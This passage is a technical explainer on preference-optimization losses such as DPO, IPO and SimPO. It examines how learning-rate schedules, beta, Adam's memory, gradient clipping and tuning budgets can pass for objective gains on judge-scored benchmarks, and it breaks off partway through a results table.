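# How much of reported preference optimization progress survives controls for the training schedule

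## What are preference optimization and a training schedule confound?

Preference optimization is a late stage in the training of a language model. Developers take a model that can already answer requests, give it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and adjust it so that answers like the better one become more likely. The stage usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it imitates example answers. The standard method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), appeared in May 2023. Researchers have since proposed dozens of alternatives, most of which replace DPO's loss function and report higher scores.

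A training run has settings separate from the loss function, such as the size of each adjustment to the model and the number of passes over the data. If researchers change these settings when they introduce a new loss function, either change could have produced the higher score. The difference in settings is then a training schedule confound.

### The DPO loss

In SFT the model sees a prompt $x$ with an example answer $y$, and training minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to the answer. This trains the model to imitate the example without teaching it which answers to avoid. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on only the better answers from a preference dataset and found that the worse answers also became more likely, at a similar pace to the better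 ones.

Preference pairs supply the missing information. Each pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to use such pairs, developers first train a reward model that scores answers. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximize its score minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' output distributions differ.

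Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reward model. The best solution to the penalized problem has a known form, in which the reward of an answer equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. Write $r(y)$ for the logarithm in that expression, the log-ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two models. A loss on the language model itself remains:

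$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \left[ r(y_w) - r(y_l) \right] \right)$$

The formula's first term, $r(y_w)$, compares the chosen answer's probability under the current model with its probability under the reference model. It is zero when training starts and positive once the chosen answer has become more likely. The second term, $r(y_l)$, does the same for the rejected answer. The difference between the two, often called the margin, is positive when the model has moved more towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one. β scales the margin. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the scaled margin into the implied probability that the chosen answer is preferred, and the negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty. Training minimizes the average penalty over all pairs.

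At the start of training every margin is zero, so every pair has a loss of $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, a margin of 10 brings the loss down to 0.31. With β at 0.5, their setting for a summarization task, a margin of 2 gives the same loss. A larger β therefore makes the loss flatten out after a smaller departure from the reference model. Even a margin of 10 can come from small changes, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. In a 300-token answer, a change of about 3 percent per token is enough. The loss constrains only the difference between the two answers. Lambert points out in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook, that DPO can therefore lower the probability of both answers, so long as the rejected one falls further.

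### Four variants in one notation

Here $r(y)$ is still the log-ratio, and $\ell(y)$ is the answer's average log-probability per token under the current model. Four of the best-known variants change DPO's loss as follows.

| Variant | Loss | Change from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) | $\left(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$ | Sets a target for the margin, so that overshooting costs as much as falling short |
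| SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) | $-\log \sigma\left(\beta[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)] - \gamma\right)$ | Drops the reference model, averages over tokens and adds a target margin γ |
| ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) | $-\ell(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p_w}{1-p_w} - \log \frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right)$, with $p = e^{\ell(y)}$ | Adds an SFT term and compares odds, so that one stage does the work of two without a reference model |
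| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) | $1 - \sigma(\beta[r(y) - z_0])$ for a good answer, $1 - \sigma(\beta[z_0 - r(y)])$ for a bad one | Scores each answer separately against a reference point $z_0$, an estimate of the KL divergence, so that it needs no pairs |

The KTO row leaves out two weights, for good and bad answers, that equal 1 by default.

Each variant addresses a specific complaint about DPO. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, noted that DPO optimizes a quantity that plays no part in generation, because a model generates its answers without a reference model. They found that after DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, wanted to train on good-or-bad labels, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons. They based the shape of their loss on prospect theory,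 Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses.

β does not mean the same thing in each row. In IPO a β of 0.1 sets a target margin of 5. SimPO's β multiplies a per-token average instead of a sum over hundreds of tokens, and Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5, some twenty times DPO's usual 0.1. ORPO has no β at all, only the weight λ. Giving two methods the same β does not hold the strength of the preference signal constant.

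### The training schedule

Training adjusts the model's parameters in small updates. For each update, a program called the optimizer takes a batch of pairs, computes which direction of change would lower their loss, and moves the parameters in that direction. The learning rate scales the size of the update. An epoch is one full pass over the dataset. UltraFeedback, a dataset common in this literature, has about 61,000 pairs, so with 128 pairs per batch, one epoch takes roughly 480 updates. Halving the batch size doubles that number.

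The learning rate seldom stays constant. During warm-up it climbs from zero to its peak over the first updates, which avoids large moves while the optimizer's running statistics are still unreliable. Many runs then use cosine decay, in which the rate falls along half a cosine wave:

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak learning rate, $t$ is the number of updates since warm-up and $T$ is the number planned. Because the schedule depends on $T$, a three-epoch run differs from a one-epoch run that is continued for longer. After one epoch, the learning rate is near zero in the one-epoch run but still about three quarters of its peak in the three-epoch run. A restart raises the learning rate after it has decayed and begins the schedule again. Training a finished model further under a fresh schedule is therefore a restart, whatever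 the method is called.

Published DPO runs differ a good deal in these settings. Rafailov and colleagues used a peak learning rate of $10^{-6}$, batches of 64 and a linear warm-up over 150 updates. Meng and colleagues settled on one epoch with batches of 128, warm-up over the first tenth of the updates and cosine decay, and searched learning rates between $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$ for each method. Ethayarajh and colleagues give $5 \times 10^{-7}$ as the default for DPO on models with 8 billion parameters, and Hong and colleagues trained their DPO baselines at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Differences in model size explain some of this tenfold range, but "DPO at its default learning rate" could still mean several different baselines. Lambert recalls that DPO caught on only after practitioners worked out the right data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates".

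### How the benchmarks produce a win rate

Most papers on new variants report results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In both benchmarks, a third model, the judge, compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and decides which are better.

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and the trained model answers each one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, compares that answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, in random order, and outputs a probability that the trained model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Such judges favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers rose from 22.9% with a prompt to be concise to 64.3% with a prompt to give as much detail as possible.

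Their remedy is a regression. For each model they fit the judge's preferences with

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(a + b \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + c\, d_x\right)$$

where $a$ stands for the model's overall quality, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. The result is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would have done had its answers been as long as the baseline's. On this measure GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also brought the benchmark's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers: the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

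Arena-Hard is smaller and harder. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score 200,000 Chatbot Arena user prompts for qualities such as specificity and complexity, then kept 500, many of them technical. For each prompt, the judge writes its own solution, then compares the model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 and rates which is better on a five-point scale. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. A statistical model turns the ratings into a win rate, and repeated resampling of the judgments gives a confidence interval. Meng and colleagues report Arena-Hard win rates without correcting for length.

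### A confounded comparison

Suppose a team invents a new loss. It tries four learning rates, keeps the best, trains for three epochs and reports a win rate of 24%. For comparison it runs DPO once, at a default learning rate for one epoch, and gets 18%. The paper reports a gain of six points. Somebody else then runs the two missing combinations:

| | Default rate, one epoch | New team's rate, three epochs |
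|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18% | 22% |
| New loss | 18% | 24% |

DPO gains four points from the new schedule alone. The new loss adds nothing under the old schedule and two points under the new one. Suppose also that DPO reaches 23% with a better learning rate that nobody had searched for, and that the new loss also scores 23% when rerun with a different random seed. Then none of the six-point gain can be credited to the new loss.

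Real papers contain milder cases. Hong and colleagues trained ORPO for up to ten epochs at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$ and DPO for up to three at $5 \times 10^{-6}$. They had reasons for the difference. ORPO has no separate SFT stage, so the model has more to learn in its single stage, and DPO's loss on held-out data was usually already rising by the third epoch. Still, a reader cannot tell from their results how much of ORPO's lead over DPO came from the odds ratio.

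Giving every method the same settings does not solve the problem either. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for every method in most of their experiments, to keep the comparison like-for-like. They also report that performance is more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting, and that KTO's best rate is usually two to ten times DPO's. By that account, the shared rate put KTO at a disadvantage, and the confound may have hidden part of its lead instead of inflating it.

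### Four parts of a reported gain

A reported gain over DPO can have four sources.

- **Objective.** The new loss function leads to a better model under comparable training.
- **Schedule.** The new method had a better learning rate, more updates or a restart that DPO did not have.
- **Tuning budget.** The researchers tried more settings for the new method before reporting its best result.
- **Chance.** The order of the data, the random sampling of answers and the judge's inconsistencies happened to favour one run.

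Tuning budget is a separate confound because trying more settings raises the best score even when the settings make no difference. The search ranges that Meng and colleagues list allow 12 combinations of learning rate and β for DPO, and 48 of learning rate, β and γ for SimPO. If every combination were equally good and scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 12 runs would average 1.6 points above the mean and the best of 48 about 2.2. Confidence intervals like Arena-Hard's do not include this variation between training runs, because they come from resampling the judgments on one finished model.

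The separate effects of the schedule and the objective need not add up to the total gain. In the invented table, changing the schedule first adds four points, and then changing the objective adds two. In the opposite order, changing the objective adds nothing, and then changing the schedule adds six. The two interact because the longer schedule improves scores more with the new objective than with the old one. A claim that the new objective adds two points is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the schedule used in the comparison.

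### Best score and ease of tuning

Comparisons like these help developers choose a method and help researchers decide which ideas to extend. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or one of its variants. If most of the gains come from schedules, the effort spent choosing and extending methods would do more good elsewhere. Lambert holds that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

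Careful studies do not yet agree on the size of the problem. Meng and colleagues warned that earlier work may have underestimated how much tuning matters and so reported weak baselines. They searched settings for every method and still found SimPO up to 6.4 points ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned DPO and seven other methods under one protocol and found that none clearly beat DPO.

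Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two questions. The first is whether a variant's best result beats DPO's after equally thorough searches. The second is whether the variant is easier to tune, meaning that it comes close to its best result over a wide range of settings or after only a few attempts. If two methods both peak at 25%, but one comes within a point of its peak at half of the learning rates tried and the other at only one in ten, their best results are equal but the first method is easier to tune. A team with compute for only two runs should choose that method, and it would probably look like the better objective in a paper that ran each method once at a default setting.

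## How can a training schedule pass for a better objective?

The size of each training update depends on the learning rate and the gradient of the loss. The gradient is a vector that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the model's parameters the opposite way. A new loss function usually changes the gradient's length as well as its direction, and a longer gradient can act much like a higher learning rate. A team that changes the loss but keeps every listed setting the same may therefore have changed the schedule too.

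### The gradients of DPO, IPO and SimPO

Write $m$ for the margin $r(y_w) - r(y_l)$, so that DPO's loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, and the chain rule adds a factor β:

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\, \nabla m$$

Here $\nabla m$ is the direction that widens the margin fastest. Because the reference model is frozen, it drops out, leaving the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected answer's. The number in front, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, is the pair's weight. Its second factor, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, is the probability, under the model's implied preferences, that the rejected answer is better. Every pair starts with a margin of zero and a factor of 1/2, as the derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows. The factor falls continuously as the margin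 grows, so pairs that the model already separates well contribute little.

IPO's loss is a square, so its weight falls in a straight line:

$$\nabla L_{\text{IPO}} = -\left(\frac{1}{\beta} - 2m\right) \nabla m$$

The weight reaches zero at $m = \frac{1}{2\beta}$, IPO's target margin. Beyond the target it changes sign, and training pushes the margin back down.

SimPO uses the difference in average log-probability per token, $s = \ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)$, in place of $m$:

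$$\nabla L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(\gamma - \beta s)\, \nabla s$$

The target margin γ keeps a pair's weight high for longer. With γ at 1, a pair whose two answers are equally likely per token has a weight of $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, whereas DPO would start it at 0.5.

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, compared eleven losses in this way. Most multiply the gradient by β, so a smaller β shrinks it. In IPO, a smaller β makes the initial gradient larger, because its weight starts at 1/β. With β at 0.1, IPO starts with a weight of 10 and DPO with 0.05, a factor of 200.

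### A built-in learning rate decay

The weights shrink as training widens the margins, at a rate that depends on the loss and on β. The table gives each loss's starting weight and the share of it that remains at larger margins. The SimPO row converts everything to summed log-probabilities and assumes that both answers have 200 tokens and start with the same average log-probability.

| Loss | Starting weight | Left at m = 5 | Left at m = 10 | Left at m = 20 | Half left at |
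|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 76% | 54% | 24% | m = 11 |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 0.005 | 98% | 95% | 90% | m = 110 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 10 | 0% | −100% | −300% | m = 2.5 |
| IPO, β = 0.01 | 100 | 90% | 80% | 60% | m = 25 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.0073 | 99% | 97% | 94% | m = 155 |

As the margin $m$ grows from 0 to 20, DPO's factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ falls from 0.5 to 0.12 (24% of its starting value) when β is 0.1, but only to 0.45 (90%) when β is 0.01. A learning rate with cosine decay falls to 24% of its peak about two thirds of the way through a run, and to 90% a fifth of the way through. The two kinds of decay multiply, so both the loss and the schedule slow down a DPO run with a β of 0.1 and a cosine schedule.

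The loss and the schedule are interchangeable in a simplified case where all pairs in the dataset have the same margin at any given moment. The gradients of two DPO runs with different β then point in the same direction and differ only in length. Under plain gradient descent, a run with β at 0.01 could follow the same path as a run with β at 0.1 if its learning rate were ten times as high at the start and 2.6 times as high by the time the margin reached 20. A DPO run could also follow IPO's path this way until the margin reached IPO's target. If one of these runs scored higher than the others on a benchmark, the schedule would account for the whole gain.

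Real runs show the decay. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) logged $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which they call the learning signal, while training Llama 3 8B with DPO on pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. It fell during training and then levelled off, along a different path for each β. For a run on UltraFeedback with β at 0.01, they report the product $\sigma(\beta m)\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at 0.25. After the first 83 steps it averaged 0.237, which corresponds to a learning signal of about 0.39 and a margin of around 45. Even with this small β, the learning signal fell by over a fifth from its starting value of 0.5.

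The weight is only part of the gradient. In the same run, the gradient's average length rose from about 30 in the first 83 steps to about 90 afterwards, so $\nabla m$ must have grown by more than the weights shrank. "Decay" here means that updates are smaller than they would have been with constant weights, even if they grow in absolute terms. Replacing the reference model with the current one, as some multi-round methods do, resets every margin to zero and the factor to 0.5.

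### What the optimizer does to the weights

Plain gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from the parameters, so multiplying the loss by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by that constant. Kruzhilov tested this by dividing DPO's loss by β, which doesn't move its minimum, and multiplying the learning rate by β to compensate. On UltraFeedback, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and four seeds per setting, the two versions took almost the same course on held-out data.

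This coupling can reverse the usual effect of β. A smaller β should let the model move further from the reference model, because the weights fade later. But it also shortens every gradient. In Kruzhilov's gradient descent runs on another dataset, HelpSteer3, the KL divergence from the reference model reached 0.83 per token with β at 0.002 and only 0.54 with β at 0.01, as the usual account predicts. With a β of 0.0005, however, the model hardly moved at all. Kruzhilov explains the pattern by assuming that progress on a pair effectively stops once its weight drops below some tolerance τ. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ gives the final margin:

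$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

If β is below 2τ, the weight starts below the tolerance τ and training never begins. The final margin is largest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks beyond that. The tolerance represents gradient noise, learning-rate decay and the limited length of the run, so the schedule helps determine which β changes the model most.

Language model developers seldom use plain gradient descent. Their usual optimizer is Adam, or its close relative AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. With $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$, it keeps two running averages:

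$$a_t = \rho_1 a_{t-1} + (1-\rho_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \rho_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\rho_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \frac{a_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \epsilon}$$

Here $a_t$ is a running average of the gradient, and $v_t$ is a running average of its square. The constant $\epsilon$, typically $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. Most implementations also correct both averages for starting at zero.

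If the loss doubles, $a_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ both double, so the update stays the same unless the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ matters. Kruzhilov estimated that, at the start of training, $\epsilon$ halved the update at a β of about $10^{-5}$ in one DPO run and $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ in another. Ordinary β values, between 0.01 and 0.2, are far larger, so Adam cancels the β in front of DPO's gradient. It also removes most of the 200-fold difference between the starting weights of IPO and DPO. Adam cannot cancel a factor that applies to only one part of a loss. For instance, raising λ in ORPO still shifts the balance between the SFT term and the preference term.

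A factor that changes during the run partly survives, and how much depends on how far back Adam's averages reach. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) gives the effective memory of $v_t$ as $1/(1-\rho_2)$ steps. This is 1,000 steps at the standard $\rho_2$ of 0.999, while the standard $\rho_1$ of 0.9 gives $a_t$ a memory of 10 steps. *Refresh-Scaling the Memory of Balanced Adam* (2026) argues that the memory should be judged against the length of training, and counts how many times it refreshes during a run. An epoch of 480 updates on UltraFeedback is less than half a refresh for $v_t$.

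Suppose that DPO's factor falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.12 over those 480 updates while the rest of the gradient stays constant. Under plain gradient descent, the last update is 24% as large as the first. Under Adam with a $\rho_2$ of 0.999, it is about 40% as large, because $v_t$ still includes the large gradients from the beginning of the run. With a $\rho_2$ of 0.95, which some language model developers prefer, the memory is 20 steps, so Adam removes nearly all of the decay and the last update is about 94% as large as the first.

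Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why β₁ = β₂ Is Dynamically Special in Adam*, derived the general rule. A fixed rescaling of the gradients does not change the update. A gradual change in their size adds a term proportional to the rate of change and to the difference between Adam's two memory lengths, so the term is zero when the lengths are equal. When they decomposed Adam's updates on gradients from real training runs, the term was substantial wherever the memory lengths differed. The built-in decay of a loss should therefore matter most in short runs with Adam's standard settings.

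Gradient clipping can weaken or cancel the built-in decay. Many training programs shrink any gradient longer than some threshold to that threshold before passing it to the optimizer. If this happens at every step, all gradients reach Adam with the same length, and a decay shared by all pairs has no effect. This may be common, since Qu and colleagues measured gradient lengths of 30 to 90 before clipping, and a threshold of 1, a frequent default, would have cut nearly all of them. In such a run the built-in decay cannot explain a higher score, although the listed learning rate may still suit one loss better than another. If only the early gradients exceed the threshold, clipping shortens those and leaves the later ones unchanged, which flattens the decay. Two papers can thus use the same loss, learning rate and β but train on different effective schedules because their clipping thresholds or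 Adam settings differ.

### Converting β between methods

SimPO's β multiplies a per-token average, so comparing it with DPO's β requires dividing it by the length of the answer. On a 200-token answer, a β of 2 is equivalent to 0.01 per unit of summed log-probability, the bottom of the range that Meng and colleagues searched for DPO. The same β is equivalent to 0.04 on a 50-token answer and 0.0025 on an 800-token one, so no single DPO β matches it across a whole dataset. Converting the target margin requires multiplying by length instead. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the two terms inside SimPO's sigmoid balance when $s$ is 0.5, which for 200-token answers is a gap of 100 in summed log-probability.

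IPO can be matched to DPO by the margin at which the weight falls to half its starting value. That margin is about $1.1/\beta$ for DPO and $0.25/\beta$ for IPO, so IPO needs a β about 4.4 times smaller than DPO's for its weight to halve at the same margin. At any shared value of β, IPO's weight reaches zero at a margin where DPO still has 76% of its starting weight.

Gorbatovski and colleagues multiply ORPO's log-odds by a β so that they can tune it like the other methods. The original loss corresponds to a β of 1. How fast the log-odds change with the average log-probability depends on the model's confidence. At an average token probability of 0.5, they change twice as fast, so on a 200-token answer the original loss also has an implicit β of about 0.01 in DPO's units.

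A comparison that gives every method the same β and learning rate therefore favours some methods over others. If the shared β is 0.1, DPO trains at a common setting and IPO stops at a margin of 5. SimPO gets the equivalent of 0.0005 on a 200-token answer, so its weights hardly change and almost no pair fades out of training. Sharing only the learning rate causes a similar but less extreme bias, because the losses start at the same pace but slow down at different margins. Meng and colleagues noticed that the best learning rate differed between methods, and in their final SimPO runs alone it ranged from $3 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ across four starting models. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that even within DPO, the best learning rate depends on the model's size.

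Researchers also can't find comparable settings by matching the training loss, because DPO runs with different β can have the same loss at different margins. Kruzhilov trained one model with a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, and another with twice the β and half the learning rate, both with plain gradient descent. Their losses on held-out data were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about three, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

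### Why run length can reverse a ranking

Answers often improve as a model moves away from the reference model, then get worse when it moves too far. If two methods move the model at different speeds, they reach their best results at different steps, so which one looks better depends on when training stops.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose that answer quality depends only on the average margin and is highest at a margin of 20. Two DPO runs, with β at 0.01 and 0.1, have the same constant learning rate. Ignore the β in front of the gradient, since Adam cancels it, and let the decay of $\sigma(-\beta m)$ pass through in full. Both runs start by gaining one unit of margin every 20 updates. Integrating $\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{2\sigma(-\beta m)}{20}$ gives these margins:

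| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| After 480 updates (one epoch) | 22.6 | 14.7 |
| After 960 updates (two epochs) | 42.7 | 21.4 |

After one epoch, the run with the smaller β is close to the best margin and the run with the larger β is well short of it. After two epochs, the larger-β run is close to the best margin and the smaller-β run has overshot it by more than 20. The ranking reverses even though both runs reach the same best quality during training. A one-epoch experiment and a two-epoch experiment would therefore support opposite choices of β, even if both were reported honestly.

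Kruzhilov's runs on HelpSteer3 show a reversal of this kind in distance from the reference model, if not in quality. The run with a β of 0.01 was further from the reference model for the first three epochs, and then the run with a β of 0.002 overtook it. Such reversals may be uncommon. Mahadik and colleagues found that, among DPO runs that differed only in learning rate and β, results after 20 to 30% of training were already a useful guide to the final ranking. The risk of a reversal is greater when comparing methods with very different decay, such as IPO and SimPO, or a one-epoch run with a three-epoch run.

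The remedy is to compare methods at several run lengths or to choose the run length separately for each method. Picking the best checkpoint from a single long run is only a partial substitute, because the learning rate has not yet decayed at checkpoints from the middle of the run.

### What no schedule can copy

The equivalence between loss and schedule was exact only because all pairs had the same margin. In a real dataset, some pairs have large margins while others are still in the wrong order. The learning rate scales all their gradients equally, whereas the loss gives each pair its own weight.

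If one pair has a margin of −10 and another has a margin of 20, DPO with β at 0.1 gives the first pair 6.1 times the weight of the second. With β at 0.01, the ratio is only 1.2. IPO with β at 0.1 gives the pairs weights of equal size and opposite sign, so it widens the first margin and narrows the second. Changing the learning rate cannot turn one of these patterns into another. If the two pairs pull the parameters in conflicting directions, the losses lead to different models no matter how long each model trains.

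Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to β. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, describe β as only rescaling gradients, and argue that the margin γ matters more because it determines where each pair's gradient fades. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, object that a larger β strengthens the gradients of misordered pairs and weakens those of well-separated ones. The formula supports Fan and colleagues, because β appears inside the sigmoid as well as in front of it. In DPO, raising β increases a pair's weight if $\beta m$ is below about 1.28, which is a margin of about 13 at a β of 0.1, and reduces it otherwise. Changing β therefore changes both the step size, which Adam largely cancels, and the relative weights of the pairs.

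The losses also weight tokens differently. DPO sums log-probabilities, so every token in a pair has the same weight. SimPO divides each answer's sum by its length, so if the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, each rejected token has four times the weight of each chosen token. Meng and colleagues point out that long answers produce larger updates in DPO and can dominate training. A schedule cannot correct this either, because long and short answers appear in the same batch.

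Adam does not even out such differences, because it normalizes the gradient only after combining the contributions of all the pairs. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) gives an example from another field. The training data came from sources with different numerical scales, and under plain gradient descent the model took about fifty times as long to learn some sources as others. Adam cut the gap to about tenfold but did not change the order in which the model learned the sources.

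Step size is hard to separate from weighting in practice. Qu and colleagues, for example, propose a method that lowers β as margins grow, so that $\sigma(-\beta m)$ stays near a target of about 0.4. On AlpacaEval 2 it reached a length-controlled win rate of 22.7%, against 19.2% for DPO. Schedules that lowered β along a preset curve between the same endpoints reached only 19.1 to 20.3%, which Qu and colleagues take as evidence that adjusting β in response to the margins matters. But a falling β also makes the weights more equal across pairs, and every run in the comparison used the same learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. DPO might have closed some of the gap with a different learning rate.

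Another of their experiments points more directly to the amount of training. They ran their method with four initial values of β between 0.05 and 0.8, and the win rates spanned 4.4 points. Runs with a large initial β had lost much of their learning signal early. Qu and colleagues then raised each run's target so that its signal, summed over all steps, would match that of a run started at 0.01. The span shrank to 1.8 points, as one would expect if much of the effect of the initial β came from the total amount of updating. The remaining difference may come from how pairs were weighted, or from noise.

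Gorbatovski and colleagues provide evidence that the schedule does not explain every difference between losses. They distinguish pairwise losses such as DPO, IPO and SimPO, which depend on the gap between two answers, from pointwise losses, which raise the chosen answer's probability and lower the rejected one's regardless of the gap. After they tuned the learning rate and β for every method, the pairwise losses still tended to do better. A search over learning rates should not remove this kind of difference, because a pointwise loss keeps adjusting the probabilities of both answers even when the model already ranks them correctly.

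## How far can learning rate and β alone move the results?

Mahadik and colleagues left DPO's loss unchanged and varied only the learning rate and β across 142 training runs. Such runs can show how much of a reported gain these settings could explain. At one model size, the gap between the best and worst settings was larger than DPO's improvement over the SFT model.

### The grid of DPO runs

Seventy of the runs used Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, in five sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (0.6B to 14B). Each model went through SFT with the same settings and then one epoch of DPO on about 259,000 preference pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a dataset that the Allen Institute for AI released with its Olmo 3 models. All five sizes shared a grid of nine settings, which combined learning rates of $1$, $2$ and $4 \times 10^{-6}$ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. Mahadik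 and colleagues extended the grid where a model's results suggested it, up to 18 settings for the 4B model. The optimizer, batch size, warm-up and decay stayed the same. The remaining runs repeated the nine-setting grid with three of Meta's Llama models and with every Qwen3 size trained on UltraFeedback.

They scored each finished model on eleven benchmarks. The four chat benchmarks were AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench (a set of multi-turn questions) and an Elo rating, all of which use a judge model to compare answers. A Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models graded the chat answers separately. The seven static benchmarks check answers against fixed criteria and cover science, arithmetic, common sense, truthfulness and following exact instructions.

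An Elo rating, familiar from chess, expresses a model's strength as a number. The difference Δ between two ratings gives the probability that the higher-rated model wins:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model in other units, in which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten.

At 4B, varying the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $8 \times 10^{-6}$ and β from 0.01 to 0.08 changed the ratings by up to about 295 points, so the best model would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's improvement over the SFT model at this size was 176 points, or a win probability of about 73%. The worst settings scored below the SFT model. If the 176 points refer to the best setting, the worst DPO model was about 119 points below the SFT model it started from and would win only about one in three comparisons against it.

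### Choosing a setting by validation loss

Elo points have no equivalent on the other benchmarks, so Mahadik and colleagues put all scores on a common scale. For each benchmark they subtracted the mean over all settings and divided by the standard deviation. They then averaged the results over the chat benchmarks, the static benchmarks or all eleven. With $Z_i$ for the average score of setting $i$, its normalized regret is

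$$\text{regret}_i = \frac{Z_{\max} - Z_i}{Z_{\max} - Z_{\min}}$$

Regret is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst. If scores were spread evenly, a random choice would have an average regret of 0.5.

Validation loss, the DPO loss on pairs held out from training, takes little compute to measure, but using it to choose a setting was about as good as choosing at random. Averaged over the five Qwen3 sizes, the regret was 0.62 on the chat benchmarks, 0.50 on the static ones and 0.53 on all eleven. At 0.6B, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat score.

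Validation loss is an unreliable way to choose DPO's settings partly because the loss depends directly on β, but comparing only runs with the same β did not solve the problem. The rank correlation between low loss and a high overall score (1 if the two orders match, −1 if one reverses the other) then ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B. Validation loss did better in an earlier search that covered wider ranges and started from differently trained SFT models, with an average regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat benchmarks. A team could therefore search DPO's settings thoroughly and still report a weak baseline if it chose the settings by validation loss and evaluated the model on a chat benchmark.

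### Chat and static benchmarks favour different learning rates

The best setting also depended on which benchmarks counted. These were the best settings on each group:

| Qwen3 size | Best for chat: learning rate, β | Best for static: learning rate, β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | $8 \times 10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4 \times 10^{-6}$, 0.04 |
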